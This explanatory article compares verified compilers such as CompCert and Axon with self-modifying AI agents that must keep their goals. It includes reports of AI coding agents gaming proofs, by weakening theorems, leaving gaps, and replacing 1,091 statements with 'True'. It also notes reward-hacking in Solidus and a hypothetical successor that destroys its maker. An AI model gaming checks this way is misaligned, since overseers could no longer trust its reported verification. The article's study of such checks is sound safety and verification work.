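# Verified compilation as a model for goal-preserving self-modification

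## What do a verified compiler and a self-rewriting agent have in common?

A compiler translates programs, usually from a language that people find convenient to write into the machine code that a processor runs. A verified compiler comes with a computer-checked proof that the translated program does only what the original allowed. In the study of artificial agents, self-modification means that a program which chooses actions in pursuit of a goal changes its own code or replaces itself with a new version. Both processes turn one program into another, and the new program must keep the original's behaviour in the case of the compiler and its goal in the case of the agent.

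Some verified compilers produce code for real products, while agents that provably keep their goals exist mostly in theory, so the compiler's method is an appealing one to borrow. How far it can work for agents depends on which properties provably persist when a program repeatedly rewrites itself, and whether an agent's values are among them.

### The parts of a compiler proof

Ordinary compilers contain bugs, some of which silently turn a correct program into a wrong one. According to the manual of CompCert, a verified C compiler meant for life-critical software, one team spent two and a half years feeding random programs to C compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler the team tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

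Ruling out such errors by proof requires a precise definition of what a program does. A *trace* is the sequence of observable events in one run: the inputs, the outputs, and whether and how the run ends. A program that adds two numbers might have the trace "read 2, read 3, print 5, stop". A *semantics* is a mathematical definition of which traces each program in a language can produce. A program usually has many possible traces, because inputs vary and because some languages leave choices open (C often does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression). CompCert's traces leave out running time and memory use, so a program that takes an hour to print 5 has the same trace as one that takes a microsecond.

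A *specification* is a formal statement of which behaviour is acceptable. The simplest kind is a set of behaviours, and a program meets it if everything the program can do is in the set. For example, many different programs meet the specification "never print a negative number", including one that prints nothing.

The central theorem about a verified compiler is *semantic preservation*, which means that the compiled program shows only behaviour that the source program could show. So if every possible behaviour of the source program meets a specification, every behaviour of the compiled program meets it too. This holds for any such specification, so the people who prove the compiler correct do not need to know what any particular program is for.

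Such proofs are too long for a person to check reliably. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes an early version of CompCert that had 42,000 lines and took about three person-years, with roughly three quarters of the lines devoted to the correctness proof. He wrote it in Coq (now Rocq), a proof assistant. The user builds the proof interactively, with some automation, and a small kernel then re-checks the finished result. In a *machine-checked proof* like this, the kernel should catch a mistake in the proof, whether the user or the automation made it.

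Every proof relies on a *trusted base*, the parts that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. For CompCert, Leroy's list includes the semantics of the source and target languages, the unverified parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turn the Coq development into a running compiler, and Coq itself. He worried least about Coq and most about the semantics, since no proof can show that a mathematical definition of C matches the language standard and programmers' understanding of C. In *Self-compilation and self-verification*, Kumar (2016) posed two questions: "is the proof valid? and did we prove the right thing?" Better tools help a good deal with the first question but less with the second.

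### What self-modification is, and why the goal should survive it

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give a precise model. An agent follows a policy π, a function from everything that has happened so far to the next action. In a self-modifying agent each action has two parts,

a_t = (ǎ_t, π_{t+1}),

where ǎ_t is what the agent does in the world at time t and π_{t+1} is the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that leaves itself alone picks π_{t+1} = π_t every time. In a variant of the model the agent picks its next utility function, the function that scores how well things are going, and its policy changes as a result. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification on this definition. A learning algorithm may respond differently to the same situation after more experience, but it follows one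 fixed policy for turning experience into responses.

Software that rewrites parts of itself already exists. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) sorts such systems by how much of themselves they can change. STOP edits the code around a language model but not the model itself, Gödel Agent and SICA edit their own running logic or implementation, and Hyperagents can also edit the component that makes improvements. Proof plays little part in this work. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts systems such as STOP and Gödel Agent, which run the changed code and judge it by the results, with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite useful.

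An agent that chooses actions by how well they serve its goal will judge the creation of a *successor*, the next version of itself, in the same way. A successor with the same goal will carry on the work, but one with a different goal will put its effort elsewhere and may even interfere with it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, imagines a system built to make paper clips that creates a more powerful system to collect steel. The steel collector starts to dismantle the hardware its maker runs on, and destroys the maker when the maker tries to intervene. Salib notes that words such as "want" and "fear" can be treated as metaphors. The argument requires only a system that acts to score well on its goal.

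*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, a research grant summary from the Future of Life Institute, makes the more modest demand that an agent, before modifying itself, should at least be able to trust the modified agent to take only safe actions. This is closer to what compiler proofs establish, since we might be able to write a specification for "safe" even where we can't write one for the whole goal.

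### The correspondence

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reduces self-improvement to a loop. A *rewriter* proposes a program q to replace the current agent p, and a *checker* accepts q only if the test V(p, q) returns 1. Compilation fits the same scheme, with p as the source program and q as the compiled one.

| Verified compilation | Self-modification |
|---|---|
| Source program | Current agent |
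| Compiled program | Successor |
| Compiler | The process that rewrites the agent |
| Correctness theorem | Guarantee that the goal is preserved |
| Specification of the program | The goal itself |

An agent can readily be treated as a source program and its successor as the compiled form, provided that someone has written down a semantics for each language involved. One difference is that a compiled program is not usually a compiler, whereas the successor of a self-modifying agent takes over the rewriting, so a flaw in one version can affect all later versions. Compilers come closest to this when they compile their own source code, as the compiler in Kumar's thesis does.

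The two differ more in how they produce the new program. A compiler applies a fixed list of transformations, and its developers can prove each one correct before anyone uses the compiler. An agent might find its next version by trial and error or get it from a language model. Nobody then has a proof about the rewriter in advance, so the checker has to verify each new version.

Compilation and self-improvement also differ in purpose. Compiler writers want a program to behave the same while using less time or memory, which CompCert's traces don't record. Self-improvement often means better behaviour. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, q improves on p only if it scores strictly higher on some objective. A chess program that finds its usual move in half the time has kept its semantics, but one that finds a better move has not, unless the original program's definition left the choice of move open.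 Strict semantic preservation would therefore forbid many of the changes that make self-improvement attractive.

The last row of the table is the weakest because an agent's goal, unlike a compiler's specification, is not given. Chlipala (2026), in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, proposes a self-improving compiler as a test case for AI safety, partly because the correctness condition for compilers is "so obvious". It is obvious because the source program and the semantics of its language together determine what the compiled program may do. Nothing comparable determines what an agent's goal is. Even when a goal is written as a formula, copying the formula may not preserve the goal. In another of Salib's examples, the paper-clip system earns credit only for the clips it makes itself. If it gives its successor the same formula, the successor earns credit only for its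 own clips, so the two compete for the same steel.

An agent seems able to preserve its goal without stating it. If its successor behaves exactly as the current agent would have, it will serve whatever goal the current code serves, just as a verified compiler preserves specifications that its developers never saw. But the successor will also repeat the current agent's mistakes. And without a stated goal, the checker has no grounds for accepting a change in behaviour, even a good one, because showing that the change is good requires knowing the goal.

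The compiler's own specification is also less complete than it looks. *The Ethical Compiler* (Bowman, 2025) discusses a program that overwrites a password in memory after using it. No later instruction reads that memory, so an optimising compiler deletes the overwrite. The password stays in memory, even though the compiler has satisfied its correctness theorem. Bowman concludes that what a program *ought* to do has to come from the programmer, because it cannot follow from facts about the code. The example does not depend on this ethical framing. The theorem protects what the semantics of C counts as behaviour, which does not include the erasure the programmer wanted.

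Researchers on both sides of the comparison have recognised this connection. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) develops proof techniques for a system that replaces itself, including its replacement mechanism, while always satisfying some safety property. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes a partly built agent of this kind for Botworld, a simulated world of robots that can inspect and reprogram one another. The work used tools from the CakeML verified compiler, and the paper estimates that the full agent would take about four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that went into the underlying tools. It nevertheless calls proofs about AI systems in general premature, because the specifications were "still unclear". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) comes from the agent side.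 It studies when a property "tiles", meaning that agents maintain it over time, for agents that maximise expected utility instead of demanding proofs.

### An agent that opens files

An invented agent, small enough to reason about completely, illustrates the correspondence. It opens files on request, checking permission each time. Its traces contain five kinds of event, each naming a file. Three come from outside: *request* (someone asks for the file), *grant* (the owner permits access) and *revoke* (the owner withdraws permission). The other two are the agent's answers, *open* and *deny*. For simplicity, there is one user, and the agent answers each request before the next event arrives.

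The agent consults an alphabetical list of permitted files. A grant puts a file on the list and a revocation takes it off. When a request comes in, the agent reads the list from the top, opens the file if it finds the name and denies the request otherwise. The specification is a single rule: after a revocation, never open the file unless the owner has granted permission again. For one file, this trace obeys the rule:

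grant, request, open, revoke, request, deny

If the last event were *open*, the trace would break it.

The program is stricter than the rule because it also denies requests for files the owner has never mentioned, which the rule doesn't cover. An agent that denied every request would satisfy the rule too, but it would be useless.

Now the agent rewrites itself, replacing its top-to-bottom search with a faster lookup. This first successor checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats. On a list of a thousand files, it needs at most ten comparisons, while the original might need a thousand. Both methods give the same answer on the same list, so the two agents have exactly the same traces, and the rule holds for the successor because it held for the original.

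The second successor adds a cache of earlier answers. A stored "yes" may remain after the permission is revoked, so the list carries a version number that goes up by one at every grant and every revocation. The agent records this number when it stores answers, and compares it with the list's current number when a request arrives. If the numbers match, the agent reuses the stored answer, if any. If they differ, it empties the cache and consults the list.

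Suppose the number starts at 0. In the trace above, the grant raises it to 1, and the agent looks up the file, stores "yes" with that number, and opens the file. The revocation raises the number to 2. At the next request the agent finds that the numbers differ, so it discards the "yes", finds the file gone from the list, and denies the request. Without the comparison, it would have reused the "yes" and broken the rule. In general, if the numbers match, nobody has changed the list since the agent stored the answer, so a fresh lookup would give the same result. The caching agent again has the same traces as the original.

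That argument assumes that every change to the list also changes the number. This is stipulated here, but in a real system the assumption would be part of the trusted base. The original agent never needed it because it read the list directly every time. The rule also has a limit that all three versions share. It mentions only opening files, while the owner presumably cares about who can read their contents. A further successor could leave copies of every file in a public folder without breaking the rule, because none of the five events records copying a file.

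## What exactly does a compiler correctness proof guarantee?

Neither rewrite of the file-opening agent changed its traces. Proofs about real compilers usually guarantee less than identical traces, because requiring them would forbid much of what compilers do. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) compares seven definitions of what a compiler might preserve. They differ in how far the compiled program may depart from the original, and in what they require when the original has an error.

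### From equal behaviour to refinement

Here S is the source program, C is the compiled program and B is a trace. S ⇓ B means that S can produce the trace B. In a trace, the program stops normally, runs forever or *goes wrong*, which means it reaches a point for which the semantics defines no next step, such as a division by zero. Leroy writes Wrong for the set of traces in which the program goes wrong.

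The strongest definition is *bisimulation*, which requires the two programs to have exactly the same possible traces:

for every B: S ⇓ B ⟺ C ⇓ B

This is too strict for C. *Formally verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes a() + b() + c(), where each function prints its own letter. The C standard lets the compiler call the functions in any order, so the source program has six possible outputs. The compiled program uses one order and produces only one of those outputs, which is still correct.

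*Backward simulation*, the formal version of semantic preservation, allows this:

for every B: C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B

This is *refinement*: the compiled program keeps every promise the source program made, but may leave fewer choices open. It is still too strict in one respect. Suppose the source program divides by zero and never uses the result. Many compilers delete unused calculations, and the compiled program then runs normally where the source program would have gone wrong. Its trace is not one the source could produce. Leroy therefore restricts the requirement to *safe* programs, those with no trace in Wrong:

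if S is safe, then for every B: C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B

*Forward simulation* reverses the arrow, so that the compiled program can do whatever the source program could:

for every B: S ⇓ B ⟹ C ⇓ B

It too has a version that ignores errors in the source:

for every B not in Wrong: S ⇓ B ⟹ C ⇓ B

Forward simulation alone is a poor guarantee, because a compiled program that sometimes behaves like the source and sometimes erases the disk would satisfy it. But compiler writers prefer to prove forward simulation, because one step of the source program often becomes many steps of machine code. A function call, for example, turns into instructions that move the arguments, reserve memory and save registers. A forward proof only has to show that these instructions together have the right effect. A backward proof also has to account for the machine's state halfway through the call, which matches no state of the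 source program.

Forward simulation implies backward simulation for safe programs if the compiled program C is *deterministic*, meaning that it has only one possible trace. A safe source program S must have some trace B, and B is not in Wrong because S is safe. By forward simulation, C can also produce B. Since C has only one trace, any trace B′ of C is the same as B, so S could have produced B′.

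A program that reads input seems to have many possible traces. Leroy's 2009 proof handles this by assuming that inputs depend only on the program's earlier outputs and that the processor makes no arbitrary choices. His 2016 account uses a looser condition that lets inputs vary freely, provided that nothing else in the compiled program varies and that the source program can accept any input value.

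The last two definitions concern specifications. Write S ⊨ Spec if every trace of S meets the specification Spec. A compiler preserves Spec if

S ⊨ Spec ⟹ C ⊨ Spec

If a source program S meets a specification of observable behaviour that rules out going wrong, then S is safe, and backward simulation for safe programs guarantees that the compiled program C meets the specification too. Preserving one particular specification does not imply backward simulation, because C can behave in ways S cannot and still meet that specification. The weakest definition on Leroy's list preserves only safety, meaning that C cannot go wrong if S cannot.

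### A small simulation proof

The following program reads a number, divides 100 by it, ignores the result and prints the number.

```
1  read x
2  q := 100 / x
3  print x
4  stop
```

*Dead-code elimination*, an optimisation that deletes calculations whose results the program never uses, removes line 2. The compiled program keeps lines 1, 3 and 4, numbered here as before.

A *simulation* proof starts with a *matching relation*, written ~, between states of the two programs. A state consists of the line about to run and the current values of the variables. Here two states match if x has the same value in both and either the programs are at the same line, or the source is at line 2 and the compiled program is at line 3. The value of q doesn't matter.

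The proof must show that both programs start in matching states, which they do at line 1, and that when the source has finished, so has the compiled program, which holds at line 4. In between, it must complete this diagram for every step of the source program:

```
source      s  --event-->  s′
            ~              ~
compiled    c  --event-->  c′
```

Given matching states s and c, and a source step from s to s′, the prover must find a compiled step from c that produces the same event and leads to a state c′ matching s′. If the source step is silent (produces no event), the compiled program may instead stay at c, as long as s′ matches c and the *measure*, a number attached to the source state, goes down. In this proof the measure is 1 when the source is at line 2 and 0 elsewhere.

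| Source program | Event | Compiled program | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| line 1 to line 2 | read n | line 1 to line 3 | 0 to 1 |
| line 2 to line 3 | none | stays at line 3 | 1 to 0 |
| line 3 to line 4 | print n | line 3 to line 4 | 0 to 0 |

The measure may rise in the first row because the compiled program also advances. Every source step has a counterpart, so the diagrams can be chained, and any source trace that doesn't go wrong is also a trace of the compiled program.

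Without the measure, the method would accept bad compilers. If line 2 were replaced with "go to line 2", the source program would read a number and then loop forever without printing anything. A faulty compiler might delete the loop, so that the compiled program prints the number. With the same matching relation, each turn of the loop is a silent step, which the compiled program can match by staying at line 3. Every diagram is then complete, even though the compiled program prints a number that the source program never prints. With the measure, the proof fails, because each turn of the loop returns the source program to the same state, and the measure of that state would have to be smaller than itself.

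### When the original program goes wrong

Suppose the input to the original four-line program is 0. The source program reads the 0, reaches the division and goes wrong. The compiled program prints 0 and stops. The proof is still valid, because the source takes no step from line 2 when x is 0, so the proof has no diagram to complete there.

This also shows why a specification has to rule out going wrong if compilation is to preserve it. The source program meets the specification "never print 0" only because it fails before printing, and the compiled program does print 0. Similarly, if an agent avoids a harmful action only because it crashes first, a successor with a valid proof may take that action.

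The C standard treats errors like this as *undefined behaviour*, meaning it places no requirement on what the program does. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 standard, including following a null pointer (one that points to nothing) and overflowing a signed integer. It also counts 52 kinds of *unspecified* behaviour, such as the order of evaluating a function's arguments, where the compiler may choose from a set of options.

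Compilers exploit undefined behaviour to produce faster code. If a program reads through a pointer and afterwards checks whether the pointer is null, the compiler may delete the check, since a null pointer would already have made the behaviour undefined. Yang and colleagues describe a case that the developers of Google's Native Client found. Routine editing had introduced an undefined shift operation, and the compiler turned a safety check for a sandbox, a barrier meant to contain untrusted code, into an instruction that did nothing.

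CompCert's theorem gives the programmer a stronger guarantee than the C standard does. If the source program performs some inputs and outputs and then goes wrong, the compiled program must perform the same inputs and outputs, after which it may do anything. Leroy calls this "improving" the source behaviour, though the new behaviour need not be better in any ordinary sense. The theorem also covers runs that don't go wrong, even if the program could go wrong on other inputs. The four-line program is unsafe if its input might be 0, so backward simulation for safe programs guarantees nothing about it, even when the input is 5. Under CompCert's theorem, the compiled program must still print 5 on that input.

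The theorem covers a self-modifying agent's unplanned cases only if the semantics of its source program defines them. Suppose the file-opening agent is a C program that keeps its permissions in an array with room for a thousand names and never checks whether the array is full. Once it is full, the next grant writes past the end, which is undefined behaviour. Until then, the successor must obey the revocation rule as the original did. After that, it could open every file to which the owner has ever revoked access without violating the theorem. Observing the original wouldn't rule this out, because its existing machine code may survive the overflow by luck, and the theorem doesn't require the successor's code to do the same.

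If the original instead handles a full array by discarding the oldest name on the list, the successor has to do the same, even if that inconveniences the user. The proof preserves a mistake if the language defines its result, but it lets the successor do anything in an undefined case. Designers can prevent this by proving that the original never reaches an undefined case, or by using a language that defines the result of every error. Java, for example, typically raises an exception and abandons the computation.

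If the original program leaves a case undefined, one successor may also handle it arbitrarily, and every later successor must preserve that choice. The compiled four-line program prints 0 on input 0, and its own semantics defines this behaviour. If a second compiler takes that program as its source, the program it produces must also print 0 on input 0.

### CompCert's theorem

CompCert translates C into machine instructions through a series of intermediate languages, each closer to machine code than the last. Early passes move side effects out of expressions and simplify loops. Later ones select instructions, assign variables to processor registers and lay out memory for function calls. Optimisations such as dead-code elimination work within one of the intermediate languages. Each pass has its own simulation proof, and the proofs combine because refinement is transitive. If the compiled program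 refines an intermediate program, and that program refines the source, then the compiled program refines the source.

Most of CompCert's proofs use forward simulation, which shows that the compiled program can reproduce every behavior of the source. This fails for the step that chooses an evaluation order, because the choice removes some behaviors the source allows. CompCert makes that choice at the start and proves directly that the step is a refinement, meaning that every behavior of the result is one the source allowed. The remaining passes start from a program whose evaluation order is already fixed.

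The final theorem, as Leroy presented it in 2016, applies to any source program S that the compiler successfully translates into a target program C. For every trace b of C, S has a trace b′ such that either b′ = b, or b′ goes wrong after some events and b begins with those same events. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, because it requires nothing when compilation fails.

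To understand this statement, a reader needs the semantics of C (2,500 lines in 2016), the semantics of assembly language (400 lines) and about 4,500 lines of definitions for numbers and memory. The reader doesn't need the roughly 10,000 lines of compilation algorithms or the semantics of the intermediate languages. Adding an optimisation doesn't change the theorem. This is attractive for self-modification, because a rewriter could become much more sophisticated without giving its overseers more to review.

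Some of the definitions simplify reality. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) note that a request for memory always succeeds in CompCert's semantics. An optimisation could in theory delete a program's check for running out of memory and still be proved correct, although they know of none that does.

CompCert's languages also treat a program's code as fixed while it runs. This simplification matters more here because the theorem doesn't cover an agent that overwrites its own instructions. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie, 2023) comes closer to this case with a just-in-time compiler, which translates parts of a program during execution and then runs the new code. It reuses CompCert's proofs to show that the whole system behaves only as its input program allows. The operations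 that install and run the new machine code are specified but not proved correct, so they belong to the trusted base.

### How the guarantee held up under testing

Yang and colleagues carried out the random testing that CompCert's manual cites. Their tool, Csmith, generates C programs that avoid undefined behaviour and don't depend on the compiler's choices, so each has only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared checksums of the variables' final values. When the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote usually identified which.

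"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes bugs reported to 11 compiler development teams. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to block a release. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

The team found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code. All six were in the unverified front end, which turns the text of a program into the form where the proof begins. Two more bugs produced instructions containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof did not rule them out because CompCert's semantics for the PowerPC processor omitted the size limit, but the assembler rejected the instructions. The team found no bugs in the middle of the compiler, where optimisations run, after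 about six years of processor time, though every other compiler had bugs there. These results describe CompCert in early 2011. Partly in response, its main developer extended the verified portion to cover some of the conversions that had gone wrong.

A decade later, Monniaux and Boulmé examined the bugs discovered since then and found the same pattern. None were in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands and prints the assembly instructions. In one extended version of CompCert, this stage printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which computes the opposite. On four processor families, a faulty routine for copying blocks of memory silently produced wrong code.

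They also found that several descriptions of machine operations omitted registers that the operations overwrite. These errors had done no harm so far because CompCert happened not to keep lasting data in those registers. If someone had added a common optimisation for functions that call no other functions, the compiler could have produced wrong code on two processor families even though every proof still passed. A self-improving system that keeps searching for faster code would be more likely to trigger such an error than a compiler that seldom changes.

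### Verified compilers in 2026

CompCert version 3.17, released in February 2026, still fixed errors in the compiler's unverified front end, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *CompCert 3.17*. Regulators have also begun to recognize the proof formally. The CompCert project announced in March 2026 that the compiler had qualified for use with a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for their choice of compiler. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation (MFC_NG)* specifies that the credit supports the objective of verifying that properties carry over from source code to object code. It does not cover whether the source code has the right properties.

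Framatome uses CompCert to compile software for nuclear reactor protection systems. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a change that shrinks the trusted base by replacing most of the unverified memory-copying code with a proved version. Framatome has not yet adopted this change. Together with a small change to the program that generates the C code, it made the affected functions 1.9 times as fast on average. Berard and Kreckel expect a proved compiler to supplement full testing of the finished system, not replace it.

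AI systems have made these proofs much faster to write. Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof of semantic preservation that a coding agent wrote in about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months to write the closely related proof that the agent used as a template. Rinard's *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes an entire verified compiler, including its language definitions and proofs, that an agent produced in 34 days under Rinard's supervision.

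Rinard's compiler had a kind of bug that proofs tend to miss. It stored data in a processor register that Apple's operating system reserves for itself. The formal model described only the hardware, which has no such restriction, so a proof could have succeeded despite the bug. An ordinary test revealed the problem. Rinard also observed that when a proof became difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion or added assumptions. The proof checker would accept a proof of the easier theorem.

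*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem on a larger scale. One expert directed parallel AI agents that ported the verified core of CompCert 3.17 from Rocq to Lean, another proof assistant, in about six weeks. An early audit found that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove, and that the code had still compiled without errors. After repeated review and repair, the agents proved all 4,908 recorded obligations, and the finished port has the same main theorem as the original.

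The team then gave an AI model 24 hours of working time to improve the new compiler. On 29 small programs, the compiled code took 11.7% less time to run than the original CompCert's, although part of the difference existed before the model started. The model changed how the compiler duplicates loops, merges functions and orders instructions, while the correctness theorem and its assumptions stayed the same.

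## Must the rewriter be trusted, or only a checker of its work?

The proofs described so far are mostly about the compiler itself, and they must be complete before the guarantee applies to any output. For rewriters that nobody can analyse in advance, compiler researchers have developed methods that check the output without proving the rewriter correct.

### Three things one could prove

Leroy sets out the options in his 2009 account of CompCert's back end. He treats a compiler as a function Comp that takes a source program S and returns either OK(C), where C is the compiled program, or an error. S ≈ C stands for whichever kind of semantic preservation the developers want, such as backward simulation for safe programs. The developers of a *verified compiler* prove once, in advance, that

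for all S and C: Comp(S) = OK(C) ⟹ S ≈ C

*Translation validation* leaves Comp unproved and adds a second program, the *validator*, which compares S with C after each compilation and answers true or false. The theorem now concerns only the validator:

for all S and C: Validate(S, C) = true ⟹ S ≈ C

The validator may return false for a correct translation. In general, some of these false rejections are unavoidable, because no procedure can decide S ≈ C for all programs.

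The validator's job is easier in *credible compilation*, where the compiler attaches a *certificate* that S ≈ C and the validator only has to check it. For the caching version of the file-opening agent, a certificate could consist of two statements. The first is that if the stored version number equals the list's number, every stored answer agrees with the list. The second is that the stored number is never higher than the list's. A checker confirms that both hold at the start, when the cache is empty, and that no grant, revocation or request can make either false. It follows that the cache never changes an answer. Without the second statement, a revocation could raise the list's number to equal the stored one, making an outdated "yes" usable. The checker has to consider only a few cases, which is easier than finding the two statements.

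*Proof-carrying code* drops the comparison with S. Whoever produces C delivers it with a certificate π that C meets a specification, and the recipient runs a checker with this property:

for all C and π: Check(C, π) = true ⟹ C ⊨ Spec

The original versions of this design used a fixed and fairly simple specification, such as memory safety. Java systems do something similar when they check the types in compiled code before running it. For richer specifications, the producer usually needs to prove first that the source program S meets the specification. A verified compiler's theorem can then turn that proof into a proof that the compiled code C meets it too.

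For the file-opening agent, the specification would be the revocation rule. A checker of this kind could accept the caching agent, but it could also accept a successor that answers some requests differently from the original, or one that denies every request. Proof-carrying code therefore allows behaviour that the original lacked but protects only what the rule covers, while validation against the original needs no written rule but allows no new behaviour.

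### Keeping the old program when the check fails

When S and C are in the same language, as they are for most optimisations, a failed check need not stop the compiler. Leroy's construction returns the source program unchanged:

```
Comp″(S) =
  Error    if Comp(S) = Error
  OK(C)    if Comp(S) = OK(C) and Validate(S, C) = true
  OK(S)    if Comp(S) = OK(C) and Validate(S, C) = false
```

By Leroy's theorem, Comp″ is a verified compiler whenever the validator is verified. If Comp″ returns C, C passed the check, so S ≈ C by the validator's theorem. If it returns S, the program has not changed, and S ≈ S. The argument does not depend on how Comp works, so Comp could be full of bugs, choose programs at random, or come from an adversary.

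The construction therefore suits an agent that doesn't understand its own rewriting process. The agent can take proposals from a language model without being able to explain or predict them, and run only those that pass the check. The construction also suits the kind of compiler Chlipala calls for in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, one that searches large spaces of alternative programs in parallel, because the search itself needs no proof.

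An agent that adopts only the rewrites its validator accepts will miss some improvements. If the validator rejects every proposal, the agent stays as it is, which is safe only while the old version remains fit to run. The validator must also be proved correct, not just tested, because a rewriter can try as often as it likes. If the validator would accept some wrong program, a long enough search may well find it.

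### What Axon's checker allowed

Axon, the compiler that Claude Code wrote under Rinard's supervision, combines a proved translator with checked optimisations. It takes programs in a small language inspired by Fortran, flattens them into a simpler intermediate language, optimises them there and generates assembly code. The flattening and the code generation have proofs that cover all inputs. The nine optimisations are unproved, but each produces a certificate that a proved checker examines. The compiler discards any optimisation whose certificate fails.

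Rinard divided the work this way because the translation steps are fairly simple and their proofs are mostly routine case analysis. The optimisations depend on subtler reasoning, and seven of the nine went through between 18 and 28 revisions. In one of these changes, the agent suggested a new rule for deciding which values to keep in registers, which made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast. It wrote the change within minutes, and the compiler could use it at once, without a new proof and without Rinard reading the code. When he later compared the two methods on three optimisations, full proofs took substantially more work, and the agent chose less efficient algorithms and data structures because they were easier to prove correct.

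Of Axon's 38,188 lines of Lean, 30,997 (81%) state and prove theorems. The unverified specifications take about 200 lines for the meaning of the source language and 500 for the target machine. The parser and the code that prints the assembly text add roughly 1,200 unverified lines. Rinard scanned all of this and found it "broadly plausibly correct", but did not audit it rigorously.

The certificate checker has about 1,000 lines of code and more than 4,500 lines of proof, while all the optimisations together have about 1,350 lines. Leroy recommends validation where the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler, but this checker is only slightly smaller than the optimisations it checks. Proving it correct is still worthwhile because one proof covers every later version of every optimisation.

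Axon's guarantee consists of three kinds of theorem:

- **Refinement:** if the assembly program halts normally, stops with a division-by-zero or array-bounds error, or runs forever, the source program can do the same. If it halts normally, the final values of the source program's variables also agree.
- **Characterization:** the assembly program can do nothing except halt normally, stop with one of those two errors or run forever.
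- **Totality:** the compiler produces an assembly program for every well-formed source program.

Characterization rules out an assembly program that jumps into unrelated code and gets stuck there. Refinement alone would allow it, because such a program has none of the listed outcomes. Totality rules out a compiler that rejects every program, which would still satisfy refinement, characterization and CompCert's theorem. This is another reason why Rinard proved the translation steps instead of checking them, because a compiler whose checker could reject a translation would not be guaranteed to produce a result. If a checker rejects an optimisation, the compiler can still use the unoptimised program. An agent that falls back on its old code likewise always has a version to run, though none of these theorems guarantees that it will ever improve.

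One of Axon's optimisations moved constant assignments out of loops, on the assumption that a variable set to a constant in a loop has that value throughout the loop. This is false for a loop that sets x to 1 and later to 2, and the checker rejected the certificate for such a loop. Where a loop assigned at most one value to any variable, the assumption was true and the checker accepted the optimisation. Nobody could have proved the optimisation correct for all programs, but the compiler could still apply it safely where it was correct.

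The checker also rejected some correct work. It could handle comparisons written like x < 5 but not those written like 5 > x, which the same loop optimisation produced. The agent had to extend the checker and then repair the checker's proof. A rewriter can improve a program only in ways its checker can verify, so a rewriter that keeps finding new kinds of improvement creates pressure to change the checker.

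Checking also took roughly 90% or more of the total optimisation time for the simpler optimisations. The slowest benchmark program took 103 seconds to compile with optimisations and about one second without, but the optimised programs ran more than five times as fast on average. This delay would be less of a problem for an agent that rarely rewrites itself than for one that does so every few minutes.

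### Mistakes that a checker accepts

Axon's checker compares programs under a model of the hardware, so it could not reject a program for using x18, a register that Apple's operating system reserves. The fix was a separate check that forbids x18 and two other reserved registers, because the hardware model had no obvious place for such a rule.

Axon's model still differs from the real processor in a smaller way. It treats a combined multiply-and-add instruction as two operations and rounds after each, whereas the processor rounds once at the end. An optimisation that introduces this instruction can therefore pass the checker and still change the last digits of a result.

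An agent can also weaken the theorem itself, as Axon's coding agent did when statements were hard to prove. Sometimes the agent instead left out part of a proof and argued that this was acceptable. Lean marks such gaps, so they are easier to find than a weakened theorem. Paraskevopoulou's essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives a similar warning about language models in general, and limits what a user must trust to the specification and the proof checker. An untrusted agent may therefore write the new program, the certificate and even the proof that the checker is correct, but someone else must control the theorem that this proof establishes.

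Several 2026 projects rely on fixed or supervised statements. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) uses an existing program as the fixed reference and has agents search for a faster program and a proof that the two are equivalent. The agents may replace the whole algorithm, and some of their verified improvements remove intermediate data structures or reorder the computation.

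Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes Solidus, a project to build a verified compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. AI agents have finished the back end, which translates from an intermediate language to Ethereum's machine code, in more than 1,700 working hours and at a cost of about $150,000. No human read or wrote any of the code, but people decided which changes to the specification were acceptable. They did so because it was unclear at first exactly what the agents could prove, and because leaving such decisions to agents tended to produce "drift or reward-hacking". A human suggestion also rescued the proof after agents had spent days on a needlessly hard version.

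Solidus now accepts optimisations from strangers if each comes with a proof of the same correctness theorem as before. Its compiled programs are almost three times as long as those of the standard Solidity compiler, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Paradigm expects some submissions to be able to exploit subtle gaps in the formal verification, and runs a second contest to find errors in its definition of Solidity.

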